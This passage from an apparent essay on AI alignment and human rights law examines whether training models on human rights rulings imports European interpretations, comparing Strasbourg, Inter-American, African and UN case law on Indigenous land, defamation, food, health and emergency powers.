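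**Retrieval.** A system can also search a database for each question and read the results before answering. Only retrieval gives the model the whole ruling, with the court's name and the date, so the model can cite it and the user can check it. Retrieval is also the easiest method to adapt to a region. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal databases for each jurisdiction, with the system choosing among them based on the user's location or the terms of an agreement. A legal aid group in Nigeria could give a model the African Commission's findings this way without the developer's help, whereas only the developer can change the pretraining data of a proprietary model. The database still has to contain something relevant, and there are no regional rulings to load for a user in Vietnam.

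So far, developers' own documents draw more on texts such as declarations than on rulings. Claude's original constitution, which Anthropic published in 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration and on Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues write that the 2026 revision does not incorporate such texts, although elsewhere they list both versions among documents that incorporate legal principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws. Kolt and colleagues give no example of a developer's document that uses a ruling by a human rights body.

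Guidance that tells an AI to comply with applicable law can still bring in human rights rulings indirectly. Where national law gives effect to the European Convention on Human Rights, the Strasbourg Court's interpretation is part of the applicable law. In a country not covered by a regional human rights court, the same rule brings in only national law and whatever treaties the state has accepted. On its own, the rule also does not protect against unjust statutes.

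### The answer to the geographic objection

Supporters can reply that the treaties are not European, since about nine in ten UN member states have joined the Covenant. This is a good answer for proposals that use only the treaty texts, but a weaker one for proposals that use rulings. About a third of the Covenant's parties do not accept individual complaints, and a government that joins a treaty containing the word "necessary" has not accepted every court's interpretation of that word.

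A stronger argument comes from comparing rulings with current practice. Companies already give their models values, which Prabhakaran and colleagues argue are Western by default. Rulings are at least public and reasoned, so people can measure their skew, which they must do before they can correct it. Anyone can count how many Strasbourg judgments concern Türkiye, read a dissenting opinion, or check whether the African Court decided a similar case differently. Companies' rules are much harder for outsiders to examine. Some developers publish their main documents, but Kolt and colleagues report that details of the specifications in use, and of the part law plays in them, are not public.

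This advantage holds only if the developer also publishes how it used the rulings. If a company privately picked 200 public judgments and summarised them in its own words, its selection could introduce as much bias as a list written from scratch.

Bajgar and Horenovsky propose three ways to handle regional differences. They would start with the rights that governments already agree on, most of which criminal law protects nearly everywhere. They would give national or regional bodies a margin of appreciation on other matters. Where bodies disagree, they would have AI systems avoid anything that any part of the adjudication system might condemn.

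A rule that AI systems should avoid anything a human rights court might condemn works well for killing or torture, where it makes little difference which region's rulings the model has learned from. It works less well for a question about publishing a politician's medical records, where privacy and free expression conflict. A system following the rule would usually refuse, in effect applying the strictest available reading of privacy. If developers applied the rule to existing rulings, that reading would often come from the court with the longest record, because a court that has decided few cases has had few chances to condemn anything.

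## The case that these rulings carry European readings into AI

Critics of human rights law have long asked whose interpretation counts as the general one. Applied to AI guidance built on rulings, their objection has four premises:

1. Most human rights rulings come from the Strasbourg Court.
2. Other human rights bodies borrow from the Strasbourg Court, so its readings also appear in rulings from other regions.
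3. On some questions, the Strasbourg reading of a right differs from the readings of other bodies.
4. An AI system that learns from the whole record will treat the most common reading as the general one.

If all four premises are true, a model built on the rulings will give people in Nairobi or Jakarta European answers to questions that other bodies answer differently. Only experiments on language models can show whether they generalise this way, but the rulings are enough to test the other three.

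Most rulings come from the Strasbourg Court, which keeps a large lead even without its repetitive cases. But the total is a poor guide to any particular right. The Court has issued a great many judgments on prison conditions but almost none on Indigenous land.

### Western rights or Western interpretation

Legal scholars accused human rights of European bias long before anyone proposed training AI on them. Many of these scholars belong to a school called Third World approaches to international law (TWAIL), which studies how international law served colonial powers and how it treats their former colonies today. Mutua's *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001), one of the best-known statements of the critique, argues that the human rights movement tells a story with three roles. The savage is a state that abuses its people, or more precisely the culture behind that state. The victim is powerless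 and innocent. The saviour is the United Nations, Western governments and large charities, and behind them the liberal thought from which their norms come. In this story, the savages and victims are generally non-white and the saviours white.

Mutua calls the body of human rights norms "fundamentally Eurocentric", and his evidence is mostly historical. Western powers were moved to write human rights law by the murder of Europe's Jews, not by slavery or colonial rule. Some of the governments that promoted the Universal Declaration in 1948 still ruled colonies, and the usual history of the movement leaves out the campaigns against slavery and empire. Mutua thinks every culture has norms that protect human dignity and norms that violate it, and that a universal set of rights should draw on all cultures. He does not conclude that human rights are bad or beyond repair, and he rejects rulers who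 use culture as an excuse for repression.

Prabhakaran and colleagues' case for human rights as common ground relies on the support those rights have found outside the West. Mutua, however, argues that non-European states' part in enforcing rights cannot in itself make those rights universal, because either Europe imposed its norms on other societies or those societies absorbed them. This claim is hard to test, because if adopting a norm counts as absorbing it, no amount of support in Africa or Asia could be evidence against him. It is easier to check his point about who was absent when the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration. The UN then had 58 members, and only four of them were African.

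If human rights themselves are Western, guidance that uses only the Universal Declaration has the same fault as guidance that uses Strasbourg judgments, and adding rulings from the African Commission would not fix it. If only the interpretation of those rights is Western, a developer can keep the treaties and change which rulings a model learns from.

Mutua mostly makes the broad claim, but one of his footnotes supports the narrow one. He observes that the human rights movement treats a person tortured by the state as a victim, but not a person who starves in a famine. He attributes this partly to the "secondary status of economic and social rights in the jurisprudence of human rights". In Strasbourg, that status largely reflects the text of the European Convention, which contains very few economic and social rights. The African Charter, by contrast, includes rights to work, health and education.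 A model that learned about rights from Strasbourg judgments would have many examples about trials and prisons and very few about food or medicine.

Legal scholars who study the courts have made the narrow claim more directly. Mujuzi asked why the African Court cites Strasbourg rather than the African Commission or the UN Human Rights Committee, which belong to treaty systems that the state in the case has joined. He warned that the Court risked criticism for "Europeanising" its jurisprudence. Neuman (2008) similarly argued in *Import, Export, and Regional Consent in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* that the Inter-American Court should pay more attention to signs that states in its region agreed with an interpretation.

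Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, apply the colonial critique to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. They criticize the practice of combining many people's preferences into one objective as if everyone had formed and expressed them on equal terms. They also argue that choices about datasets and benchmarks determine which kinds of knowledge get into a model. The paper is short and conceptual, has no data and does not discuss rulings, but its point about datasets also applies to collections of case law.

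Supporters of human rights in AI governance tend to worry about problems other than European readings. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, argues that human rights law can supply authoritative definitions of contested terms such as fairness and equality. The three criticisms she sets out are weak enforcement, failure to change underlying structures, and co-optation by the organisations the law should restrain.

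### Who cites whom

*In someone else's words* (Christensen 2023) counts the African Court's references to outside international courts in its 49 merits judgments from 2013 to 2020. Thirty-four of the judgments had at least one such reference. Of the 206 references, 133 were to the Strasbourg Court, 49 to the Inter-American Court, and most of the rest to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states.

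The African judges cited Strasbourg far more than any other outside court, but less than its number of judgments would suggest. Christensen notes that Strasbourg had delivered about 20,000 judgments and the Inter-American Court about 481. If the African judges had picked at random from these, about 98 percent of their references would have been to Strasbourg. The actual share was 73 percent. Relative to the number of judgments available, they cited the Inter-American Court about 15 times as often as Strasbourg. The study leaves out references to UN treaty bodies and other African courts, so Strasbourg's share of everything the African Court cited must be lower.

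The African Court has good reasons to look abroad. It is young, and according to the Asser Institute's *Asser researcher writes on the practice of the African Court* (2020), it has much less case law of its own to build on than the courts in Europe and the Americas. The African Charter requires its interpreters to "draw inspiration from" international human rights law, and the Court can apply any human rights treaty that the state in the case has ratified.

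The effect on the law is clearest in a group of 24 fair trial cases against Tanzania. The African Charter does not mention free legal aid, but the Covenant does, and Tanzania is a party to it. In *Alex Thomas* (2015), the African Court took four factors from Strasbourg to decide when a defendant is entitled to a free lawyer: the seriousness of the offence, the severity of the possible sentence, the complexity of the case and the defendant's personal situation. In the later *Onyachi* case, the Court presented the factors as its own and cited a Strasbourg judgment only as a further reference. In *Jonas* and *Isiaga*, it cited no outside judgments at all.

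Christensen calls this process internalisation and argues that the African Court turned borrowed authority into its own. This explains why the Court's references to other courts fell over time and rose again when new subjects came up, such as the right to work or the death penalty. For AI, this means that citation counts understate the European influence. A model that read only *Jonas* would learn a European test from an African judgment, and nothing in the text would show its origin. A developer who added African rulings to balance Strasbourg's would in this case add the same test again.

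A court that borrows a European test can also leave out changes another region has made to it. To decide whether a trial had taken too long, the African Court used three factors that Strasbourg had developed and the Inter-American Court had adopted. In 2008 the Inter-American Court had added a fourth, the effect of the delay on the person involved. The African Court cited only older Inter-American cases, so its test left out the fourth factor.

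In its first merits judgment, *Mtikila v. Tanzania* (2013), the African Court applied a European approach to a part of the Charter that has no European equivalent. The Charter gives people duties as well as rights, and Article 27(2) requires them to exercise their rights with due regard to others, collective security, morality and common interest. In the 1990s, Mutua had defended this language of duties as an African contribution to human rights. The Court used the article to test restrictions on rights, which it held must be lawful, have a legitimate aim and be proportionate. It remarked that the European Court takes the same approach. According to Christensen, the judgment nullified the article's duties. But the result favoured individuals, because the Court ruled against a government that was defending limits on who could stand for election.

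Strasbourg rarely cites other regional human rights bodies in return. *The ECtHR, transregional dialogues and global constitutionalism* (Sandholtz, 2020) reports that of more than 18,000 Strasbourg merits judgments up to 2015, 60 cited the Inter-American Court and 16 cited the African Court or Commission. A broader count by the ACtHPR Monitor, a blog on the African Court, includes dissenting opinions and finds 19 judgments that refer to the African Charter and 26 that refer to the African Commission's reports and declarations. *Borrowing and Nonborrowing among International Courts* (Voeten, 2010) also found that Strasbourg judgments rarely cite other courts, although individual judges often do so in separate opinions.

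The African judges cite Strasbourg by choice. Christensen points out that the courts introduce most of the references and use them to support conclusions against governments. Sometimes the government cites Strasbourg, because Strasbourg's case law defers more to national authorities. Sandholtz sees the exchange as a benefit. In the working paper *Human Rights Courts and Global Constitutionalism* (Sandholtz, 2019), he argues that when courts share precedents, basic norms develop in common across regions, and people in regions without a court can use these shared interpretations as a baseline. Borrowing could have this effect, but because it goes mostly one way, a large part of the shared baseline will be European.

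### How Strasbourg's case law entered *Konaté v. Burkina Faso*

Lohé Issa Konaté edited *L'Ouragan*, a weekly newspaper in Burkina Faso. In 2012 he published articles accusing a state prosecutor of corruption. A court convicted him of defamation, public insult and contempt, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. It also shut the newspaper for six months and ordered him to pay about 6 million CFA francs in fines and damages. He complained to the African Court, which ruled in his favour in December 2014.

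Article 9 of the African Charter protects the right to express opinions "within the law" but does not specify whether the law itself must be reasonable. Burkina Faso had a law against defamation, so the government would have won on a literal reading. To assess the law, the African Court used the same three-part test as in *Mtikila*. Christensen reports that the Court drew extensively on Strasbourg's judgments about free expression to work out which restrictions are legitimate.

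The African Court also used sources from outside Europe. It relied on the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* for what counts as a law, and on an African Commission ruling, *Good v. Botswana*, for the principle that people in prominent public roles must accept more criticism than private citizens. The Covenant, which Burkina Faso had ratified, also contains the necessity requirement, so that requirement is not only European.

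The Court accepted that the conviction had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, but found the prison sentence disproportionate. It held that states may not jail people for breaking laws on speech except in serious and very exceptional circumstances, such as incitement to hatred or violence. The Strasbourg Court had set out a very similar rule ten years earlier in *Cumpănă and Mazăre v. Romania*, where it said that prison for a press offence is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances and gave hate speech and incitement to violence as examples.

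The African Court could have gone further. *General comment No. 34* asks states to consider decriminalising defamation and says that imprisonment "is never an appropriate penalty" for it. In 2010 the African Commission had called on governments to repeal their criminal defamation laws. Four of the African Court's judges wanted to rule out all criminal penalties for defamation, but the majority allowed penalties short of prison, which is also roughly Strasbourg's position.

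*Konaté* therefore supports the claim about borrowing but is weaker evidence of harm. The majority might have reached the same compromise without the European cases, and those cases helped a journalist against a government whose law met the literal terms of the Charter. Mujuzi's question still applies, because an African body and a UN body had already taken positions on criminal defamation that protected journalists more.

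### Whether a state may log, mine or clear Indigenous land

Comparing how each system answers the same question can help test whether European readings differ. May a state log, mine or clear land that an Indigenous people holds by custom, without a written title? The European and American Conventions, the African Charter and the Covenant do not mention Indigenous land, so each body had to answer by interpretation.

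| Ruling | Facts | Rights relied on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Awas Tingni v. Nicaragua*, Inter-American Court, 2001 | The government licensed a company to log about 62,000 hectares of forest claimed by a community without a title | Property; judicial protection | Violation |
| *Saramaka People v. Suriname*, Inter-American Court, 2007 | The government granted logging and mining concessions in the territory of a people whose ancestors had escaped slavery | Property, read with self-determination | Violation |
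| *Endorois v. Kenya*, African Commission, 2009 | The government removed herders from land around Lake Bogoria to create a game reserve, and later allowed ruby mining there | Property, religion, culture, natural resources, development | Violation |
| *Ogiek v. Kenya*, African Court, 2017 | The forest service gave hunter-gatherers 30 days to leave the Mau Forest, citing conservation | Property, religion, culture, non-discrimination, natural resources, development | Violation |
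| *Poma Poma v. Peru*, UN Human Rights Committee, 2009 | The government diverted groundwater to a city, which dried out an Aymara herder's alpaca pastures | A minority's right to enjoy its own culture | Violation |
| *Hingitaq 53 v. Denmark*, Strasbourg Court, 2006 | In 1953 the government moved Inughuit people in Greenland off their hunting grounds to make room for a US air base | Property | Inadmissible |
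| *Handölsdalen Sami Village v. Sweden*, Strasbourg Court, 2010 | Landowners won a judgment that Sami herders had no right to graze reindeer on their land in winter | Property; fair trial | Property claim inadmissible; violation only because the case took too long |

In *Awas Tingni*, Nicaragua had treated an indigenous community's forest as state land because the community had no deed. The Inter-American Court reasoned that the words of a human rights treaty have a meaning independent of national law, and that this meaning develops as living conditions change. "Property" in the American Convention therefore included land that a community holds in common under its customs. Possession was enough to entitle the community to an official title, and the state had to mark out the land and grant one. The Strasbourg Court had called the European Convention a "living instrument" in 1978, so the Inter-American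 Court used a method with a European precedent to reach a result that no European ruling had reached.

In *Saramaka*, the Inter-American Court set conditions for development on such land. The state has to consult the people, give them a reasonable share of the benefits and first have an independent body assess the environmental and social impact. A large project with a major impact also needs the people's free, prior and informed consent, and no project may threaten their survival as a people. The Court later applied the duty to consult in *Sarayaku v. Ecuador*, where, as Gunawan recounts, it held Ecuador responsible for authorising extractive activities without consultation.

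The African Commission followed the Inter-American Court closely in *Endorois*. It found that traditional possession has the same effect as a title granted by the state, and that removing the community was disproportionate to the aim of creating a reserve. It also found a violation of the right to development, a right found in the African Charter but not in the European or American Conventions. The community had neither a proper say in the project nor an adequate share of its benefits.

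The African Commission also cited in support a Strasbourg judgment, *Doğan v. Turkey* (2004), in which villagers without registered titles won protection for land the authorities had excluded them from.

In *Ogiek*, the African Court rejected Kenya's conservation argument because the government had not shown that the Ogiek were the main cause of damage to the forest. The evidence pointed to settlement by others and to logging concessions that the government had granted. The Court used the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples to interpret the Charter's right to property, and gave more weight to possession and use than to the power to sell. Christensen notes that the Court used Inter-American case law to develop the right to culture. In 2022 it ordered Kenya to give the Ogiek collective title and pay about 158 million Kenyan shillings in compensation.

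The Covenant does not protect property, so the UN Human Rights Committee relied on Article 27, which gives members of minorities the right to enjoy their own culture. Herding was part of Ángela Poma Poma's culture, and she did not have to prove ownership. The Committee found that Peru had neither consulted her community nor commissioned an independent study of the impact. It held that measures which substantially interfere with such activities require the community's free, prior and informed consent, not just consultation. The measures must also be proportionate so as not to endanger the community's survival.

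The Committee does not always rule against development. In *Länsman v. Finland* (1994) it allowed a small quarry on land where Sami people herded reindeer, because the impact was limited.

In *Hingitaq 53*, the Strasbourg Court held that it could not rule on the relocation because it had happened a few months before the European Convention took effect for Denmark. The Court could examine only the compensation that Danish courts had later awarded, and it found that they had struck a fair balance. In *Handölsdalen*, the herders said that their people had always used the land in winter, but they could not prove long use, as the Swedish courts required. The Strasbourg Court held that such a claim counts as a "possession" only if it has a sufficient basis in national law. Since the Swedish courts had rejected the claim, the herders had no possession to protect.

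An earlier case, *G and E v. Norway* (1983), is closer to the question. Two Sami complained about a hydroelectric dam that would flood grazing land. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Strasbourg Court, accepted that a minority's way of life could fall under the right to private and family life. But it found that the flooded area was small and that the country's economic interests justified the dam.

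The main difference is what determines whether the people have a right. The Inter-American and African bodies derive the right from the people's own customs and require national law to recognise it, while in *Handölsdalen* the European Court of Human Rights left the question to national law. A people whose government has never recognised their claim, which is the usual situation in a land dispute, would have a good case before the Inter-American Court and a poor one before the European Court.

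### What a model that knew only the Strasbourg cases would answer

If asked whether a government may license a mine on land that a people holds by custom, such a model would probably answer that it usually may. It would treat the people as having no property to protect unless national law recognised their claim. Where it did, the answer would depend on whether the government had struck a fair balance between the people's interests and the country's, with some latitude for the government's view. The model would treat compensation as important, but nothing would prompt it to mention consent or a share of the benefits.

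This answer would be wrong for many users. Gunawan writes that in 2025 the Indonesian authorities arrested and prosecuted members of the Maba Sangaji community in North Maluku who had protested against nickel mining on their customary territory. Indonesia has no regional court, but it has joined the Covenant, so the most relevant reading is the Human Rights Committee's in *Poma Poma*. If a model gave the Strasbourg answer, the community would read that its case depends on national law. But the Committee reads the Covenant as requiring a community's consent to measures that substantially interfere with its traditional livelihood.

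The example is less damning than it looks, because the Strasbourg Court has never directly decided the question. *Handölsdalen* was a dispute with private landowners, and the relocation in *Hingitaq 53* happened too early for the Court to judge. Few Indigenous peoples live in the Court's member states, so it has had few chances to develop the law. *Doğan* suggests that the Court could protect land without a registered title in a suitable case. Much of the difference may therefore come from which cases people brought rather than from a European theory of property. A model would not take this into account, and would treat a few unsuccessful complaints as a general rule.

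European courts do not always use the Strasbourg reading either. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Norway relied on Article 27 of the Covenant when it found that wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated Sami herders' right to their culture.

The example also shows a tension in the argument for European skew, because the Strasbourg reading on Indigenous land is unusual. The Inter-American Court has decided more than a dozen cases on the subject, and the African bodies have followed it. An AI system that searched for rulings on Indigenous land would find mostly Inter-American ones. A system would give the European answer only if its sources came from Strasbourg alone, or if it applied Strasbourg's general doctrines on property without looking for rulings on Indigenous land.

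The objection is stronger where the Strasbourg Court has issued many rulings and interprets a right differently from other bodies. Freedom of expression may be one such area, since the Human Rights Committee rejects the margin of appreciation that the Court gives to governments. Religious dress may be another, since the Court upheld France's ban on face coverings in 2014 and the Committee found in 2018 that the same law violated the Covenant.

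### Where the bodies agree

Defenders of the rulings reply that such disagreements are exceptions. Christensen describes the regional courts as "brothers in arms" that rarely have reason to conflict. Sandholtz cites the ban on torture as an example of a norm that now binds every state under customary international law, whether or not it has joined a treaty. In 2012 the International Court of Justice went further and called the ban a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by agreement.

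The wording of the treaties supports this. The European and American Conventions, the African Charter and the Covenant all prohibit torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, without listing any exceptions. The bodies have also reached the same result on a harder question, whether a court may sentence someone to a beating. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the Strasbourg Court ruled that birching a 15-year-old on the Isle of Man was degrading. The Human Rights Committee found against Jamaica in 2000 over a sentence of strokes with a switch, the African Commission against Sudan in 2003 over the lashing of students, and the Inter-American Court against Trinidad and Tobago in 2005 over flogging.

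This is good evidence that a model with only Strasbourg judgments would answer correctly about torture almost anywhere. It is weaker evidence that the bodies reached their views independently, because the African Commission cited *Tyrer* in the Sudan case. *Regional Courts and Human Rights in the Developing World* (Kingah, 2013) reports that the ECOWAS Court also relied on two Strasbourg judgments, *Selmouni v. France* and *Cenbauer v. Croatia*, when it ruled for a Gambian journalist whom the authorities had detained and mistreated.

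Citation studies are also a poor way to find disagreement, because courts mostly cite rulings that support their own decisions. When the African Court ruled on mandatory death sentences in *Ally Rajabu v. Tanzania* (2019), it cited both the Inter-American Court and Strasbourg with approval. Those citations don't show that almost all of Strasbourg's member states have abolished the death penalty by treaty, while the African Charter does not mention it. The African Court ruled against death sentences that leave the judge no choice, not against the penalty itself. A model that treated the European position as general would tell a Tanzanian defendant that human rights law forbids any death sentence, which the African Court has not held.

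## What the African Commission and Court add

The African Court took much of its fair trial law from Strasbourg, but the African Charter differs substantially from the European Convention. It protects peoples as well as individuals, imposes duties on individuals, and includes a right to health under which anyone can bring a complaint. Scholars who value the African system argue that its rulings therefore answer questions Strasbourg has rarely faced. Heyns and colleagues call the regional systems "a rich source of jurisprudence". In their comparison, the African system recognises both duties and peoples' rights "extensively", while the European system has no peoples' rights and mentions duties only in connection with free expression.

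In a 2001 ruling against Nigeria, the African Commission wrote that human rights law "must be responsive to African circumstances" and that "there is no right in the African Charter that cannot be made effective". If so, a developer who leaves out the African rulings misses whole subjects that more Strasbourg judgments would not cover.

### What the Charter contains

| Subject | African Charter | European Convention |
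| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural resources | Article 21: peoples "freely dispose of their wealth and natural resources" | Nothing |
| Development | Article 22: peoples' right to economic, social and cultural development | Nothing |
| Environment | Article 24: peoples' right to a "general satisfactory environment" | Nothing in the text |
| Health | Article 16: the best attainable physical and mental health | Nothing in the text |
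| Work and education | Articles 15 and 17 | Education only, in a protocol |
| Duties | Articles 27 to 29, including a duty to support parents in need | A mention in the article on free expression |
| Emergencies | No clause that lets a state suspend rights | Article 15 lets a state suspend most rights |
| Privacy | Nothing in the text | Article 8 |

The first three rows list rights of peoples, though the Charter does not define "peoples". A group can use these rights to complain about harm to its land or economy that no single member could prove as a personal loss. The Commission relied on the right to development in *Endorois*, its ruling on Kenyan herders. Complaints about the social rights in the next two rows go through the same procedure as complaints about torture. Most European law on social rights is in a separate treaty, the European Social Charter, which the Strasbourg Court does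 not apply.

The African Commission and Court add least on duties. The Charter's text would support an AI answer saying that adults owe something to their parents and community, but the African Court turned the main duties clause into a European-style test for restrictions on rights. A developer who wanted to reflect African thinking about duties would have to work from the Charter's text and from scholars such as Mutua.

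The Commission has gone further than the European Court of Human Rights in protecting rights during emergencies. In a case against Chad in the 1990s, it held that the Charter does not let states derogate from rights, or suspend them, even during a civil war. If a model relied only on European law, its answer to a user living under a state of emergency would be that the government may, within limits, suspend the right to a fair trial, which the Charter does not allow. But the Commission has not been entirely consistent. In a later ruling it singled out the Charter's equality articles as "non-derogable", a label that would be redundant if the Charter allowed no derogation at all.

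The Charter also protects several rights only "within the law" or subject to conditions "previously laid down by law". Lawyers call these phrases claw-back clauses, because a government could use an ordinary statute to take back rights the treaty grants. The Commission has ruled that such a statute must itself meet international standards. A model trained on the Charter but not on the Commission's rulings could wrongly treat a repressive law as a lawful restriction.

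Articles 60 and 61 list the other sources the Commission uses when it interprets the Charter. Article 60 covers African human rights instruments, the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration and other UN and African texts. Article 61 adds subsidiary sources, including other treaties that African states recognise, African practices consistent with international norms and, last, legal precedents and doctrine. A Strasbourg judgment can enter only as a precedent, so it can aid interpretation but has no authority of its own. Developers could copy this ordering for users in Africa by consulting African texts and rulings first, then UN sources, and Strasbourg judgments only on points the others leave open.

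### Oil pollution in Ogoniland

The 2001 ruling against Nigeria concerned the Ogoni, a people of the Niger Delta. Two non-governmental organisations brought the complaint: the Social and Economic Rights Action Center (SERAC) in Nigeria and the Center for Economic and Social Rights in the United States. Neither was a victim, which would have been an obstacle in Strasbourg. The Commission praised the Charter for allowing such complaints.

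*Social and Economic Rights Action Center (SERAC)* (2022), the text on the website of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, sets out the allegations. A consortium of Shell and the state oil company, which held the majority share, allegedly dumped toxic waste and let badly maintained equipment spill oil near villages, and people suffered skin infections, breathing problems and a higher risk of cancer. Nigeria's military government did not require safety studies, kept scientists out and did not consult the communities. When the Ogoni protested, soldiers burned villages, shot people as they fled, and destroyed crops and animals. One memo from the state's security task force called for "ruthless military operations".

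The military government never answered the complaint. The civilian government that replaced it sent a diplomatic note admitting that "a lot of atrocities were and are still being committed by the oil companies". The Commission therefore accepted the complainants' account without testing it against a defence, although its members had visited Ogoniland in 1997 and seen the damage. It also excused the complainants from going to the Nigerian courts first, because military decrees had removed those courts' power to hear such claims.

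The Commission began its reasoning by setting out four duties that every right places on a state:

- To respect a right, the state must not interfere with it, for example by seizing resources that people use to feed themselves.
- To protect it, the state must stop others, including companies, from interfering, through laws and effective remedies.
- To promote it, the state must help people exercise it, for example by raising awareness or building infrastructure.
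- To fulfil it, the state must work towards making the right a reality, which can mean providing food or social security directly.

The Commission then applied these duties to each right. It said Nigeria was entitled to produce oil and that the income could pay for Nigerians' social rights. But the rights to health and to a satisfactory environment required the government to allow independent monitoring, publish environmental and social impact studies before any major industrial project, inform the people at risk and give them a real chance to take part in decisions. The Commission traced Article 21, on natural resources, to colonial rule, when outside powers took Africa's wealth. It found that Nigeria had violated the article by letting private companies devastate the Ogoni's well-being.

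The Charter does not mention housing or food, so the Commission derived rights to both from other rights. If soldiers destroy a house, they harm its owners' property, health and family life, all of which the Charter protects. The Commission based the right to food on the rights to life, health and development. At a minimum, that right requires a state not to destroy or contaminate food sources, let private parties do so, or prevent people from feeding themselves, and Nigeria had done all three.

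The Commission found violations of seven articles. It appealed to the government to stop the attacks, prosecute the officials responsible, compensate the victims, clean up the land and rivers, and assess the impact of future oil projects.

An AI system could use the minimum rules on food with little change. For example, an agent planning a drainage scheme could check whether the plan would contaminate a fishery, allow a contractor to do so or cut farmers off from their fields. Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal for AI limits leaves out positive rights because providing things is the state's job. *SERAC* shows that a social right can have a negative core, so their approach could include a ban on destroying people's food without requiring an AI system to feed anyone. However, the duty to fulfil binds governments, and nothing in the ruling suggests that it also binds software developers.

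The ruling would also improve answers to users. Suppose a fisherman in the Delta asks whether the government is responsible for a private company's spill. A model with only European sources could still say yes, because the European Court of Human Rights also requires states to control private polluters. The court has found violations over severe pollution since the 1990s, mostly under the right to respect for home and private life. In 2024 it extended that right to climate change in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, though the judges declined to offer a concrete remedy, according to the foreword to Almutawa and Magliveras. The European answer would therefore focus on the effects on the fisherman's own home and health. The African one would add that his community has its own claim, which covers its natural resources and a say in the project.

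Some of the reasoning came from outside Africa. The Commission took the four duties from a European textbook, citing the Norwegian scholar Asbjørn Eide, and supported the duty to protect with one judgment from the Inter-American Court and one from the European Court of Human Rights. Its definition of forced eviction came from a UN committee. But the Commission applied these ideas to a list of rights that the European Court could not have supplied.

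### Mental health care in a poor country

In 2001, two mental health advocates, Purohit and Moore, sent the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights a complaint on behalf of patients in the psychiatric unit of The Gambia's main hospital. The country detained such patients under the Lunatics Detention Act, a 1917 law last amended in 1964. The Commission's *Purohit and Moore / Gambia (The)* records that the Act allowed detention on the certificates of two doctors, who did not have to be psychiatrists. It set no maximum period and gave patients no way to appeal. The government said that most stayed two to four weeks. Patients in the unit could not vote.

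The government argued that patients could have sued for false imprisonment or challenged the Act in the constitutional court. But legal aid was available only to people facing the death penalty, and the Commission thought that the patients were likely to be "picked up from the streets" or from poor families. The Commission accepted the case because a remedy that only the wealthy could afford was not realistic for them. When an AI model advises someone on a complaint, the usual advice to go through the national courts first is therefore incomplete if that person cannot pay a lawyer and has no legal aid.

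On the merits, the Commission found discrimination and held that the Act's use of the words "lunatic" and "idiot" violated dignity. It also held that the lack of any appeal violated the right to have one's case heard. It adopted the UN Human Rights Committee's view that any condition on the right to vote must have an objective and reasonable basis in law, and found no such basis.

Its treatment of health has had more influence. Article 16 promises everyone the "best attainable" state of health. The Commission acknowledged that millions of Africans do not fully enjoy this right because their countries are poor. It then read into the article a duty to take "concrete and targeted steps", using the resources available, to realise the right without discrimination. The Gambia had fallen short because the Act had no therapeutic aims and the government had not provided resources or programmes to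 match. The Commission urged it to replace the Act, have experts review every detention in the meantime, and provide adequate care.

Poverty thus changes what a state must do but does not cancel its duty. If a user in a poor country asked whether an empty clinic violated their rights, an AI system that followed this reasoning would consider what money the government had, what it planned to do, and whether it treated some patients worse than others. It would not treat every shortage as a violation or assume that a poor government has no obligations. It would find few examples of such questions in Strasbourg judgments.

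The phrase "concrete and targeted" is close to the wording of a 1990 General Comment by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, so here, too, the Commission was adapting an idea from elsewhere. In *Purohit*, it cited its own rulings, UN principles on mental illness, the Human Rights Committee and Botswana's Court of Appeal, but no Strasbourg judgment. The African Court, by contrast, cites Strasbourg more than any other outside court. Judging by this small sample, the Commission's rulings would do more than the Court's to offset a European skew.

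However, the Commission held that the Act did not violate the right to liberty, even though it fell short of international standards, because Article 6 was "not intended to cater for" people who need medical help. The European Court of Human Rights had taken a different view in *Winterwerp v. Netherlands* (1979), holding that a state may detain someone for mental illness only on objective medical evidence of a serious and continuing disorder, and that the person must be able to have a court review the detention. A model that always preferred the African ruling for African users would give detained patients a narrower reading of the right to liberty than European patients would get. On this point, a developer would do better to use UN standards and foreign precedents, which appear further down the Charter's list of sources.

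### The Commission's work on AI

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights first addressed AI directly in February 2021, in its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (Resolution 473). The resolution calls on states to ensure that AI is compatible with the rights and duties in the Charter. It urges them to have AI systems from other continents "made applicable to the African context", and to take African values seriously when they write rules for AI, to address "the global epistemic injustice that currently exists". Epistemic injustice is unfairness in whose knowledge counts. The values it names include Ubuntu, which it defines as the shared humanity that connects people, and freedom from the domination of one people by another.

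In Resolution 473, the African Commission, itself a human rights body, makes a version of the objection to European readings. It also demands that people affected by an AI decision be able to understand it easily, and that technologies with far-reaching consequences remain under "meaningful human control", which it wants codified as a human rights principle. It had already applied that phrase to weapons in its 2015 General Comment on the right to life.

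The resolution committed the Commission to a full study. The commissioner in charge, Solomon Ayele Dersso, planned a consultation on a draft in Kigali for the end of September 2024, according to Future Media News' *African Commission on Human and People's Rights (ACHPR) Focal Point* (2024). Another commissioner, Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, co-led the study, according to *Have your say* from the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria. The Commission released the draft for public comment on 8 April 2025. ICNL's *Comments on ACHPR Study of Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies in Africa* (2025) presents the joint recommendations that African digital rights groups made in response that June.

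The draft, *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), is about 145 pages long and goes through the Charter right by right. One part covers peoples' rights, including development, economic self-determination and a clean environment. The draft argues that AI mostly comes from Western countries and reflects their cultural, social and economic circumstances. It proposes mainly practical remedies: support for African languages, systems that work with poor infrastructure, local expertise, and laws against companies that take Africans' data without proper consent. A short chapter covers African ethics in AI governance.

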